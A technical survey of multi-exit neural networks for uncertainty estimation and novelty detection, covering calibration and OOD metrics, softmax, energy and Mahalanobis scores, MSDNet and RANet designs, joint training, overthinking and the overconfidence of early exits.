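# Multi-exit neural networks for uncertainty estimation and novelty detection

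## Uncertainty, novelty and how their detection is measured

A multi-exit neural network has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers, so that one input yields several predictions. The classifiers, called exits, share one stack of layers, the backbone, and the last exit is the network's ordinary output. Engineers have mostly wanted such networks for speed, since an easy input can leave early and skip the remaining layers. Researchers have also used exits, as well as the intermediate layers of ordinary networks, to estimate how far a prediction can be trusted and to detect inputs unlike the training data. Early layers respond to local features, such as an edge or a patch of texture, and late layers to features of the whole picture, so an unfamiliar input may look normal at one depth and odd at another. Whether using several depths works better than careful use of the last output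 alone depends partly on how one measures success, and the usual measures do not always agree.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier passes a picture through its layers in order. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, its features, and the final layer produces one score for each class in the training data. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

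pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest pₖ is the prediction, and that pₖ is its confidence. The sum runs only over the classes in the training data, so a digit classifier divides all its probability among the ten digits whatever the picture shows. It rarely divides it evenly, even when the picture shows no digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%.

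Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because the loss covers only the training images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trace part of the problem to the shape of the function the network computes. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of such units is linear within each of many regions of the input space. An input moved far enough in one direction enters a region that extends forever. The logits there grow at different rates, so the largest one's lead over the others keeps growing and its softmax probability tends to one. Pixel values are bounded, so no real photograph lies that far out, and the result is better read as a warning than as an explanation of every overconfident prediction. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti,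 Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) discusses a second cause that does affect real photographs, "feature collapse", in which the layers map an unfamiliar picture onto the same features as a familiar one. Nothing computed from the final features can then tell the two apart. Earlier layers might still hold the difference, which is a large part of the reason to read them.

### Three tasks

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). This distinction helps to separate three tasks that people often conflate when they discuss "uncertainty".

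A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Error prediction means picking out the ID images that the classifier has got wrong. OOD detection, or novelty detection, means picking out images from outside the training distribution, which may not belong to any of the available classes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) separate the two tasks in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, because the errors lie inside the training distribution.

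A classifier that does well at one task may do badly at the others. One that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every image and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences do not help find its errors. Halving all the confidences of a good error predictor ruins its calibration but does not change how it ranks images.

### Measuring each task

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compare, in each bin Bₘ, the share of correct answers with the average confidence:

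ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the first group and 24 of the second are correct, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. The best possible ECE is 0. Calculating ECE requires correct labels, so it is normally measured only on ID images, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence is reliable on images of something new.

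For OOD detection one needs a score, with high values meaning "familiar", and a threshold below which the detector rejects the input. Suppose a detector gives 20 ID images these scores:

98, 97, 96, 95, 93, 92, 90, 88, 87, 85, 83, 81, 79, 76, 74, 71, 68, 63, 55, 42

and gives 10 OOD images the scores in the top row below. The bottom row counts the ID scores that lie above each of them.

| OOD score | 89 | 72 | 66 | 58 | 51 | 47 | 38 | 30 | 22 | 15 |
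|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID scores above it | 7 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, and the bottom row adds up to 175, so the AUROC is 175/200 = 87.5%. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%. The same calculation measures error prediction if correct predictions replace the ID images and incorrect predictions replace the OOD images.

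FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. To accept 19 out of 20 ID images here, the detector must accept every image that scores 55 or more. Four of the ten OOD images (scoring 89, 72, 66 and 58) are then accepted too, so the FPR95 is 4/10 = 40%.

A small change can affect the two measures differently. If the ID image at 55 had scored 50, the threshold would drop to 50 and the OOD image at 51 would also be accepted. FPR95 would rise to 50%, while AUROC would fall only from 87.5% to 87%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few least typical ID images, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use.

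FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is easy to misread because it treats ID inputs as the positives. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID, which is the dangerous error because the novelty goes undetected. In a medical test, a false positive is a false alarm, and even Lu and colleagues, who define FPR95 correctly, describe it as a propensity for false alarms. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, already treats ID inputs as the positives. Some papers report the complement, the share of OOD inputs correctly rejected at the same threshold.

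Neither number reflects how rare novel inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector above would reject about 5,000 ordinary ones and 60 of the 100 novel ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other, and they also report a precision-based measure.

In real networks, good calibration and good novelty detection do not always go together. Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested how well they detected images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A plain softmax network and their own method, which uses the density of training features around the input, both had an ECE of 0.85%, but their AUROCs were 94.4% and 97.9% respectively. A third method, SNGP, had a higher ECE of 1.8% but was better than the plain network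 at detecting images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes, with an AUROC of 91.1% against 89.4%.

### An ambiguous digit and a shoe

These differences come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and falls when similar examples are added to the training set.

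A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 gives a digit classifier aleatoric uncertainty. Careful readers would disagree about the label, and a thousand more such examples would not settle it, so the right output is something like 0.5 for each digit. A photograph of a shoe gives the classifier epistemic uncertainty. The shoe is not ambiguous, but the classifier was never trained on shoes, and a few thousand labelled examples would remove the uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for ID inputs, because it measures ambiguity between the possible labels, and none of the digit labels applies to a shoe.

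They built a test of this contrast, Dirty-MNIST. The classifier trains on clean digits and ambiguous ones, which a generative network makes by blending the internal codes of two real digits. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, supplies the OOD images. As of late 2025, *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes this test as the main community standard for testing the two kinds of uncertainty.

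On this test, the entropy of the softmax output measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. It is high for ambiguous digits and low for clean ones, but it can take any value for clothing. Networks trained on the same data from different random starts may give the same OOD picture high or low entropy. A detector that rejects high-entropy inputs would therefore reject ambiguous digits, which it ought to keep, and might well accept clothing. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits, but only in a residual network with a constraint on how much each layer may stretch distances. In two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

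Another way to detect the shoe is to combine the predictions of several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) defines a deep ensemble as a group of networks, five by default, that start from different random weights, train separately on the same task, and predict with the average of their softmax probabilities. Deep ensembles are still commonly used as a baseline for uncertainty estimates, though each prediction requires as many passes as there are networks. Multi-exit networks apply the same idea with less computation by using exits on one backbone in place of separate networks.

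### Three scores from a single output

The simplest detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, uses the confidence itself, which is the maximum softmax probability MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ. It works better than one might expect from the 91% figure for noise, because confidence on OOD images is often high but tends to be lower than on ID images, and detection depends only on the ranking. With this score, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

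Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of (8, 2, 1) and (3, −3, −4) give identical probabilities, with a maximum of 0.997, because the second set is the first minus five. The energy score keeps the level:

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is usually 1, and low energy means the input is familiar. For the two sets of logits, −E is about 8 and 3. Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed the score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) and showed that the logarithm of MSP equals E(x) plus the largest logit. Training tends to lower E(x) for ID images and raise the largest logit, so the two partly cancel and MSP loses information. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image has a confidence of 1.0 and a −E of 11.19, while an image of a house number has a confidence of 0.99 and a −E of 7.11.

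On a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD sets, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, one of the six, FPR95 improved by 13 points while AUROC fell slightly. Which score looks better on a given dataset can therefore depend on the measure.

The Mahalanobis score leaves the logits aside and works with the features f(x) of the layer before them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a single covariance matrix S, which all classes share, from the deviations of the N training images from their own class means:

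S = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ of xᵢ's class)(f(xᵢ) − μ of xᵢ's class)ᵀ

M(x) = maxₖ [ −(f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ) ]

The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. A deviation therefore counts for more in directions where training images differ little. On a CIFAR-10 network tested against SVHN, this single-layer score raised the AUROC from the baseline's 89.9% to 93.9%. Lee and colleagues improved the result further by using other layers, and much later work builds on this extension.

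No score is best in every setting. *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) tested all three on WideResNet, an ordinary network, and on the last exit of MSDNet, a multi-exit network. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are percentages averaged over ten OOD datasets.

| Score | WideResNet: AUROC | WideResNet: FPR95 | MSDNet, last exit: AUROC | MSDNet, last exit: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
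| Maximum softmax | 89.0 | 56.8 | 89.7 | 49.9 |
| Energy | 90.0 | 35.3 | 90.5 | 33.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.3 | 35.5 | 82.8 | 75.2 |

The Mahalanobis score roughly matches the energy score on one network and performs far worse than the plain baseline on the other. So a gain from using several layers or exits means little unless the comparison includes the best single-output score for the same network.

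### Near and far

OOD inputs also differ in difficulty. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) calls a set near-OOD if it differs from the ID set only in meaning, with new classes in similar pictures, and far-OOD if it also differs plainly in style or subject. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD. Far-OOD inputs are usually easier to detect, and the plain softmax network of Mukhoti and colleagues has an AUROC of 94.4% on SVHN and 89.4% on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet-1K, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 object classes, a common far-OOD set is Textures, which has 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern.

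Most OOD sets in the literature are far-OOD, according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). This matters for any claim about shallow layers, because colour and texture may well distinguish a house number from photographs of animals and vehicles but should help less when both sets contain ordinary photographs of objects.

The survey by Lu and colleagues divides current detectors into those that change the classifier's training, those that adapt the classifier to the test data, and post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a trained network without changing it. Much recent work starts from CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text, which can score a photograph against class names alone. On ImageNet-1K with four commonly used OOD datasets, the survey reports an average AUROC of 90.8% for MCM, an early CLIP-based detector, and 96.7% for the later AdaNeg. Choosing a method is still hard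 because performance varies so much with the data.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Some of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K contain many images of ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each set and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of those from Places, 57.0% from Species and 25.6% from Textures, against 2.5% from a set of iNaturalist plants. Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the object is incidental, as in Textures, where many of the "striped" images show zebras.

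Novelty test images that contain objects from the training classes can penalise the better model. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network recognised the oranges in the background, and its confidence was counted as a false positive. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which was counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for maximum softmax and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

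Contamination can make a published score hard to interpret. A detector that accepted 95% of the Places images containing a known object and rejected all the others would be close to ideal, but its FPR95 would be about 57%. AdaNeg's figure in the survey is 34.3%. If the contamination estimate is right, AdaNeg must be rejecting at least two-fifths of the images containing a known object, which improves its score. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, from 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. Many detectors did not consistently outperform maximum softmax on it.

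The other flaw concerns what counts as OOD. Some evaluations include altered or newly taken pictures of known classes. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among its near-OOD sets. The first consists of ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, and the second of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Detecting such changes can be useful, but a good classifier should still recognise a blurred dog as a dog. "Full-spectrum" evaluation, which Lu and colleagues describe and *OpenOOD v1.5* includes, instead requires the detector to accept these pictures as ID, so rejecting the same picture can be correct in one paper and an error in another. Blur and noise alter the fine local detail that early layers pick up, so a detector that reads several layers probably has an advantage when such pictures count as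 OOD, which it would lose when they count as ID.

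## How networks with several exits are built and trained

To build a multi-exit network, engineers divide a backbone into blocks, B₁ to B_b, and attach a classifier Cᵢ to the output of each block. Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues (2026), in *SQUAD*, write the prediction of exit i for an input x as

fᵢ(x) = Cᵢ(Bᵢ(… B₂(B₁(x)) …))

The blocks run once, and each exit reuses the computation of the blocks before it. The last exit's prediction is f_b(x). Many designs attach classifiers to only some of the blocks.

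Joint training adjusts the blocks and the classifiers together to reduce a single loss. For an image x with the label y, this is

L(x, y) = ℓ(f_b(x), y) + Σᵢ βᵢ · ℓ(fᵢ(x), y), with i running from 1 to b − 1

Here ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that an exit assigns to the correct class, and βᵢ is the weight of exit i. Suppose three exits assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the correct class. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, so if all the weights are 1, the first exit contributes about two-thirds of the total. Lower weights for early exits shift the training towards the deeper ones.

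Classifiers on intermediate layers were first used to aid training. Deeply supervised networks, from 2015, used them to improve the final output and then discarded them, as Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) describe in *Shallow-Deep Networks*. BranchyNet, from 2016, kept them in the finished network so that easy inputs could exit early.

### One image, three exits

Early exiting needs a rule for when to stop, and the most common rule is to take the first exit whose maximum softmax probability reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the input is a photograph of a dog curled up on a sofa. Block 1 computes its features, and exit 1 gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.41. Both are below the threshold, so block 2 processes the features from block 1. Exit 2 gives "dog" 0.71, which is still too low, so block 3 runs and the last exit gives "dog" 0.93. A photograph of a dog facing the camera might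 reach 0.95 at exit 1, and blocks 2 and 3 would not run. If no exit reaches the threshold, most systems return the last prediction, while Kaya and colleagues return the most confident one.

The thresholds usually come from a computing budget. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, assume that the same fraction q of the images reaching any exit will leave there. The share of all images leaving at exit k is then proportional to q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹. For example, suppose a network has three exits, and reaching them takes 30%, 60% and 100% of the full computation. If q is 0.5, then 57% of images leave at the first exit, 29% at the second and 14% at the third, and the average image uses 49% of the full computation. Huang and colleagues solve for the q that fits the budget, then choose thresholds that produce the corresponding shares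 on held-out images.

Those held-out images are all ID, so this procedure doesn't account for novelty. An unfamiliar picture that gets a confidence of 0.9 at exit 1 leaves there, and the later exits never process it. A detector that compares exits has to run all of them, so it loses the computation saved by exiting early. How much computation the exits add depends on their design. Kaya and colleagues added six small exits to VGG-16 with almost no increase in computation, although the number of parameters rose from 21.2 to 26.8 million. Guan, Ouyang and Zhang (2026) found in *UniExit* that running BranchyNet-style exits increased the computation of ResNet-50 by about a third.

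### What changes with depth

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. A 3×3 convolution computes each feature from a 3×3 patch of the layer below, so three such layers in a row give a receptive field of 7×7 pixels. Spatial resolution is the number of positions at which a layer stores features. Convolutional networks reduce it at intervals by pooling, which merges neighbouring positions, or by strided convolution, which skips some of them. Once the resolution has halved, each further 3×3 convolution widens the receptive field by four pixels instead of two. Later layers also combine edges and patches of colour into larger, more abstract patterns such as faces.

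Depth and resolution are separate design choices. In an ordinary convolutional network they change together, with deeper layers having lower resolution and covering more of the image, which is why people often use "shallow" and "local" interchangeably. But a network can also shrink the image at the start and classify it after a few layers, so that a shallow exit covers the whole scene without its fine detail, or it can keep the full resolution through many layers.

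### Why ordinary networks make poor hosts

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a single exit to an existing design. On CIFAR-100, they tried six evenly spaced positions for the exit in a residual network (ResNet), where each block adds a correction to its input, and in a DenseNet, where each layer receives the features of all earlier layers. They weighted the added exit and the last one equally in the loss.

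The added exit was much less accurate when placed early in the network. In the ResNet, its accuracy rose in steps, with large gains just after the pooling layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that early layers lack coarse features, which summarise large parts of the image and which a classifier needs to assign one label to the whole image.

Adding an exit reduced the accuracy of the ResNet's final output by up to 7%, with larger drops when the added exit was earlier in the network. The paper's explanation is that training pushes the early layers towards features that immediately help the nearby exit, so they lose information that later layers need. The DenseNet's accuracy fell much less, which fits this explanation because its later layers can still use features from before the exit. However, the two networks also differ in other ways.

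### A grid of scales and depths

Their own design, Multi-Scale DenseNet (MSDNet), is the multi-exit network on which Lin and colleagues compared softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores. It arranges features in a grid, with depth running across and scale running down. The first layer produces features at every scale. For CIFAR images these are 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions. If xₗˢ stands for the features at depth l and scale s, with larger s meaning coarser, each later layer computes

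xₗˢ = [ h(x₁ˢ, …, xₗ₋₁ˢ), g(x₁ˢ⁻¹, …, xₗ₋₁ˢ⁻¹) ]

The square brackets mean that the network stores the two results side by side. Here h is an ordinary convolution over all earlier features of the same scale, and g is a strided convolution over features from the next finer scale. The finest scale uses only h.

All of MSDNet's exits use the coarsest scale, so the first exit has coarse features available after only a few layers. The finer rows preserve detail for later layers. The dense connections let those layers bypass features that training has shaped for an earlier exit. In the single-exit experiment, MSDNet's early exits were much more accurate than those of the other two networks. With early exiting, MSDNet matched a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 using a tenth of the computation.

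Early and late exits in MSDNet both classify from a coarse summary of the image, but early exits do so after less processing. Combining them therefore may not simply combine local with global features. If the exits disagree about an unfamiliar image, the cause may be the difference in processing more than the size of the region each exit covers.

### Low resolution first

MSDNet computes fine-scale features even for images that do not need them. *Resolution Adaptive Networks for Efficient Inference* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Resolution Adaptive Network (RANet), which processes low-resolution features first and moves to higher resolutions only when needed. An initial layer turns the image into base features at several resolutions, and each set of base features has its own sub-network. Sub-network 1 processes only the lowest resolution and has several exits. If none of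 their predictions is confident enough, sub-network 2 starts from higher-resolution features, and its blocks also take in sub-network 1's features, enlarged where necessary to match. The process continues until an exit reaches the confidence threshold or the last sub-network finishes. Each sub-network shrinks its features back to the lowest resolution before its exits classify them.

RANet adds depth from one exit to the next within a sub-network, and adds resolution from one sub-network to the next.

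| Network | What the first exit uses | What later exits add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | Few layers, high resolution, small receptive field | More layers at lower resolution |
| MSDNet | Few layers, with coarse features available at once | More layers, which can still draw on fine detail |
| RANet | Low-resolution features only | More layers at that resolution, then higher resolution |

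On ImageNet, RANet and MSDNet both reached about 74% accuracy at their last exits, but RANet used about 27% less computation. With a smaller budget of a billion operations per image, RANet reached about 68%, roughly five points more than MSDNet.

The pictures that needed RANet's later exits show what low resolution leaves out. One showed an owl on a man's hand, and the people in the picture probably made it harder for the early exits to classify. Another showed a hummingbird so small that shrinking the features may have erased it. Pictures of German shepherds exited early when the dogs' faces were fully visible but needed the last exit when the faces were partly hidden, perhaps because the network had to rely on the texture of the fur. These are selected examples with conjectured causes, but they suggest that RANet's first exit would also miss a novelty that is small or consists of fine texture.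 The early layers of an ordinary network, by contrast, do pick up fine texture.

### Exits that compete during training

In joint training, each exit's loss produces a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce that loss. The last block receives a gradient only from the last exit, but the first block receives the sum of the gradients from all k exits. If these gradients vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the sum is k times that of one gradient, which makes training unstable. Dividing the whole loss by k would fix this problem in the first block, but the gradients in later blocks would become very small and those blocks would learn slowly.

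*Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes gradient equilibrium, which rescales the gradients at each branching point and leaves the predictions unchanged. In a network with k exits, the gradient from exit i is multiplied by 1/(k − i + 1) at branch i, and the gradient arriving from all later exits by (k − i)/(k − i + 1). With three exits, the factors are 1/3 and 2/3 at branch 1, and both are 1/2 at branch 2. Block 1 then receives 1/3 of the gradient from exit 1 and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the gradient from each of exits 2 and 3. Each block gets the average of the gradients from its own exit and all later ones, and the variance of an average cannot exceed the largest of the separate variances.

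In five-exit MSDNets, gradient equilibrium raised the accuracy of every exit on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues achieved a larger gain at the last exit on CIFAR-100, from 71.8% to 73.3%, by feeding each exit's logits into the next exit.

Gradients from different exits can conflict even when they are stable. In *ADC-RANet*, Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients from RANet's low-resolution and high-resolution exits align poorly. On CIFAR-100, the first two exits of the low-resolution sub-network reached 68.3% and 70.7% accuracy when they trained it alone, but 67.5% and 69.7% when they trained all the sub-networks together. The later exits therefore slightly harmed the early ones, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that an early exit can harm the last one.

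Their improved network adds a channel-attention module, which gives more weight to the most useful features when one sub-network passes them to the next. It is also trained with cascaded distillation, in which each exit learns from both the correct label and the probabilities that the following exit produces. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduces the overconfidence of RANet's exits and raises their accuracy. Averaged over three training runs on CIFAR-100, the full combination raised accuracy from 67.4% to 70.7% at the first exit and from 74.3% to 77.1% at the last. Distillation accounted for most of the gain at the first exit, while the other changes contributed more at the last.

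The conflict remained when Severino de Araujo and colleagues trained the early exits by distillation alone and kept the correct labels for the late ones. The late exits improved by about a point, but the early exits became slightly worse.

Such techniques may weaken novelty detection. An exit trained to imitate its neighbour will probably disagree with it less often, and some detectors rely on that disagreement. Li and colleagues count greater agreement as a success, and report that the first two exits ranked images by confidence much more similarly after the exits were linked. A network tuned for fast, accurate classification may therefore not be the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though none of these experiments tested that.

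### Joint training or a frozen backbone

The alternative to joint training is to freeze the weights of a trained network and train only the added classifiers. The exits then cannot interfere with one another or with the original output, but they must use features that were trained only for the last layer. Kaya and colleagues compared the two approaches on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They placed six exits between about 15% and 90% of the network's total computation. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In every case, the sixth exit was the most accurate of those added.

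| Network | Original output | Best added exit, frozen backbone | Best added exit, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9 | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3 | 54.6 | 62.2 |
| MobileNet | 59.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 |

Joint training worked better than freezing the backbone for all four networks, including at their early exits. On CIFAR-10, with computation limited to a quarter of the original, the Wide ResNet with early exiting reached 67.0% with a frozen backbone and 85.2% after joint training.

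These results seem to conflict with the 7% drop that Huang and colleagues measured. The weights in the training loss probably explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues weighted the added exit and the last one equally. Kaya and colleagues started each added exit at a weight of 0.01 and gradually raised it to the share of the network's computation needed to reach that exit, so the first exit's weight never exceeded about 0.15. Harm to the last exit therefore seems to depend on how the network is trained, and it is not inevitable in ordinary designs.

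Joint training changes the backbone, so a jointly trained network may detect novelty better than an ordinary one simply because its features are better, even if combining the exits adds nothing. Freezing the backbone avoids this confound because the exits and the original output share the same features, but it leaves the exits weaker.

### Right early, wrong at the end

Kaya and colleagues found many cases in which an exit is less reliable than the one before it. They say that a network "overthinks" an image when any exit before the last is already correct. Often this only wastes computation. By their count, 95% of CIFAR-10 images, 81% of CIFAR-100 images and 69% of Tiny ImageNet images did not need the full network. In the more serious case, which they call the destructive effect, an early exit is right and the last one is wrong. Many later writers use "overthinking" mainly for this case.

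The destructive effect accounted for up to half of a network's errors. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the Tiny ImageNet test images. An earlier exit had classified some of these correctly, and they made up 16% of all test images. Always choosing a correct exit when one existed would raise accuracy from 59% to 75%.

No real system can do that, because it would need to know the answer already. With six extra predictions per image, one will sometimes be right only because the predictions switch between two similar classes. The correct early predictions in these cases also had an average confidence of only about 0.3, against about 0.6 for other correct predictions, so a confidence threshold would usually reject them. The figure of one half is a better indication of how often exits differ than of how many errors they could correct.

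A deliberate attack gives clearer evidence that early layers can hold information that the last output does not reflect. Kaya and colleagues used a VGG-16 network into which an attacker had trained a "backdoor" that made it answer "dog" for any picture with a small white square in the corner. On pictures with the square, the fourth exit was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the last 12%. Stopping at the first exit with a confidence of at least 0.8 restored accuracy to 84%.

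They also found 46 Tiny ImageNet images that only the first exit classified correctly. In one, the last exit classified a partly peeled banana as ice cream. Heat maps of a few of these images suggest that the first exit relied on the object's general shape and the last on small details. One would expect the opposite if early exits were purely local. The sample is small and includes only images that the first exit classified correctly and the last did not.

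Guan and colleagues try to make later exits more dependable through training. Their system chooses an exit by the time available, going as deep as the deadline allows, which makes sense only if deeper exits are usually better. They give deeper exits larger weights in the loss and add a penalty whenever the probability of the correct class falls from one exit to the next:

L_mono = Σₖ max(0, pₖ − pₖ₊₁)

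Here pₖ is the probability that exit k gives to the correct class. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 at three exits would give a penalty of 0.2. With both changes, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 76.2% to 80.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 74.4% to 75.9% on ImageNet, and large drops in confidence became less common. The gains for a smaller network, MobileNetV2, were under one percentage point. The penalty needs a correct label, so it acts only on training images and does not directly limit how confidence changes across the exits for novel images.

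### A bound on exit depth

Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, prove that joint training limits how many exits of a ResNet can perform badly on the training data, however deep the network is. They treat the network as a system to be steered, with the block number as time, each block's weights as the steering commands, and the loss at each exit as a cost that accumulates. The best solutions to such problems often spend most of their time near one efficient state, much as a long drive stays mostly on the motorway. Control theorists call this the turnpike phenomenon.

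The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that there exists an infinitely deep ResNet whose average training loss at exit k is at most c·ρᵏ, where c > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1. This bound on the achievable loss shrinks by a factor of ρ with each block. Püttschneider and colleagues prove that fully connected ResNets with ReLU units can meet this condition, but they do not prove it for the convolutional networks in their experiments. The second assumption is that training ends within a fixed distance δ of the lowest possible joint loss, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

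The argument is short. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight of every exit except the last, which has a weight of 1. If one cuts the infinitely deep network off after N blocks, its weighted intermediate losses add up to at most γc/(1 − ρ), and its final loss is at most c. The joint loss J of the trained network can exceed this by no more than δ:

J ≤ γc/(1 − ρ) + c + δ

Every exit whose average loss is above a level ε adds at least γε to J, so the number of such exits is at most the right-hand side divided by γε. With c = 2, ρ = 0.8, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 12.5, so at most 25 exits can have an average loss above ε = 0.5. This limit is the same for a network with 50 exits or 5,000, but it does not restrict a network with 20.

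A second theorem, about early exiting, follows from this. With a suitable threshold on the entropy or the maximum softmax probability, every training image reaches the threshold within a fixed number of exits that does not depend on the network's depth. Any training image that leaves before the last exit also gets the correct label. However, the fixed number could be very large. The loss is an average, so one image among 50,000 with a loss of 1 adds only 0.00002 to it, and a limit that covers every image must be much looser than one that covers the average. The theorem is therefore little help in deciding where to place exits in a network of normal size.

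The experiments used ResNets with 18, 36 and 54 blocks. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy levelled off close to 100% after at most 30 blocks, and the curves for the different depths were similar. Test accuracy followed a similar course but ended about seven points lower. Test loss fell and then rose with depth, because the network became increasingly confident in its wrong answers. For misclassified images, deeper exits therefore gave worse estimates of uncertainty than shallower ones.

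The theorems' assumptions and conclusions concern only the loss on labelled training images, so they do not apply to ID test images or OOD inputs. A photograph of a shoe has no correct label in a digit classifier, so it has no loss to bound. It could leave at the first exit with high confidence or pass every exit without reaching the threshold, and neither outcome would contradict the theorems. Püttschneider and colleagues mention OOD methods only as a possible route to guarantees beyond the training data.

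## How far the confidence of an exit can be trusted

Once the confidence at an exit reaches the threshold, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the later blocks. Overconfidence in an ordinary classifier misstates how likely an answer is to be right, but in an early-exit network it can also make the answer wrong. In the example of the dog on the sofa, exit 1 slightly favoured "cat" but fell short of the threshold of 0.8, so the last exit could correct the mistake. If exit 1 had given "cat" a confidence of 0.85, the network would have answered "cat", however good its later exits were.

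### Overconfidence, exit by exit

The expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute values, so it does not show whether an exit is overconfident or underconfident. Severino de Araujo and colleagues therefore also measure each exit's signed bias, its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which is positive when the exit is overconfident. The table gives their results for RANet on CIFAR-100, with and without MixUp training. The shares and accuracies are for an exit threshold of 0.8.

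| Exit | Images stopping (%) | Accuracy on them (%) | Signed bias | With MixUp: images stopping (%) | With MixUp: accuracy (%) | With MixUp: signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 87.7 | +0.07 | 41.3 | 95.1 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 65.6 | +0.29 | 12.9 | 85.7 | +0.10 |
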